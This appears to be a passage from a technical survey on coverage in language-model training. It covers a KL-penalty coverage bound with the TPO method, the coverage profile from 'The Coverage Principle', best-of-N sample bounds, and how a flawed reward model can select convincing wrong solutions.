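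They prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a higher value also has a better guarantee of covering the optimal policy. Let π* be the best policy under the penalty, and let "gap" be the difference between its value and that of π, both after subtracting the penalty. For the policies they consider, with rewards between 0 and R,

average of π*/π over the responses of π* ≤ 1 + κ(exp(2R/β)) · gap/β,

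where κ(z) = (z − 1)²/(z − 1 − log z), which is close to z when z is large. With R = β = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 1.9. So data from a high-value policy also help the learner explore what the optimal policy would do. Without the penalty, two arms can differ in reward by a tiny amount while the policy that always picks one never tries the other, so a small gap doesn't imply coverage. The penalty has to be strong for the bound to be useful. At β = 0.05, exp(2R/β) is already about 2 × 10¹⁷.

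Their practical method, TPO, estimates how often each candidate policy's responses beat those of the policy in training. It collects more data from candidates that win but still tests the others occasionally. If no candidate does better, the policy in training generates its own data.

They tested TPO by training an 80-million-parameter model to summarize news articles, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, TPO's summaries beat those from training without any reused models 54.0% of the time, with a margin of 1.2 points. They won 53.3% of the time against training using only the worst candidate and 50.6% against training using only the best. The gains are small, but TPO came close to the results of training with the best candidate and did not require identifying that candidate beforehand.

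### Coverage that comes from pretraining

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning depend on the starting model producing good responses often enough for these methods to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Coverage Principle* why pretraining on next-token prediction provides this coverage. Here the starting model π̂ takes the place of the log, and it has to cover good responses.

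They measure the model's failures with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where y comes from the distribution π_D that produced the training text. A lower value is better. If it is 2% at N = 100, then 2% of responses from π_D are at least 100 times less likely under the model. When an exact checker picks the winner, best-of-N loses at most Cov_M + ε relative to π_D if N is at least 2M · log(1/ε) and Cov_M is at most ½. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that takes 921 samples.

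Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from π_D to the model plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. KL is an average of log ratios, so a few badly missed responses can dominate it. For example, if a response has probability 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a training set of 500 examples. The maximum-likelihood model may then give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model still covers the other 99.9% of the probability.

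The divergence also tends to grow with response length. It bounds coverage failure through Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1), for N above e. With a divergence of 20 nats, this bound guarantees a coverage failure of at most 10% only if N is at least exp(201), far more samples than anyone could draw.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can do much better than this. Suppose a model gives 1% of 10,000 training responses only a thousandth of their true probability. This lowers its log-likelihood by 100 × log(1,000), or about 691 nats. A maximum-likelihood model fits the data at least as well as π_D, so it could underweight those responses this much only by gaining at least 691 nats from fitting noise in the others. The theory limits how much a model can gain that way, and the limit does not depend directly on response length. The result assumes that the model class contains π_D, and it concerns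 the best possible fit. With one pass of ordinary gradient descent, coverage can still worsen with length, though rescaling the gradients removes this dependence in the simplified models they study.

Experiments tested the theory on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing among valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model became less likely to produce the paths for the rarer kind. When N was large, coverage predicted the chance of finding a correct path in N attempts better than KL divergence did. In a second experiment, graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage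 profile did not.

Calculating Cov_N directly is usually impossible because the distribution behind the training text is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead use a tournament to choose among saved versions of a model. They compare each version with every other and measure the share of held-out responses to which the other version assigns at least N times as much probability. A version's score is the largest of these shares, and they pick the version with the lowest score. In the first graph experiment, the tournament chose versions that found correct paths more often than the version with the lowest KL divergence did. The tournament only compares versions with each other, so a response that every version misses does not affect the result.

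### Good coverage with a bad reward model

These results assume a reward that correctly identifies success. Coverage of good responses ensures that a search can find them, but selecting them also requires accurate scores for the bad responses the search also finds.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and gives a convincing wrong solution 5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly contain both. An exact checker will select a correct solution, but a reward model that scores the convincing wrong solutions higher will select one of those, even if the model's success rate rises to 2%. Fixing the reward model requires labels on the wrong solutions it currently scores highest, from raters who can find the mistakes.
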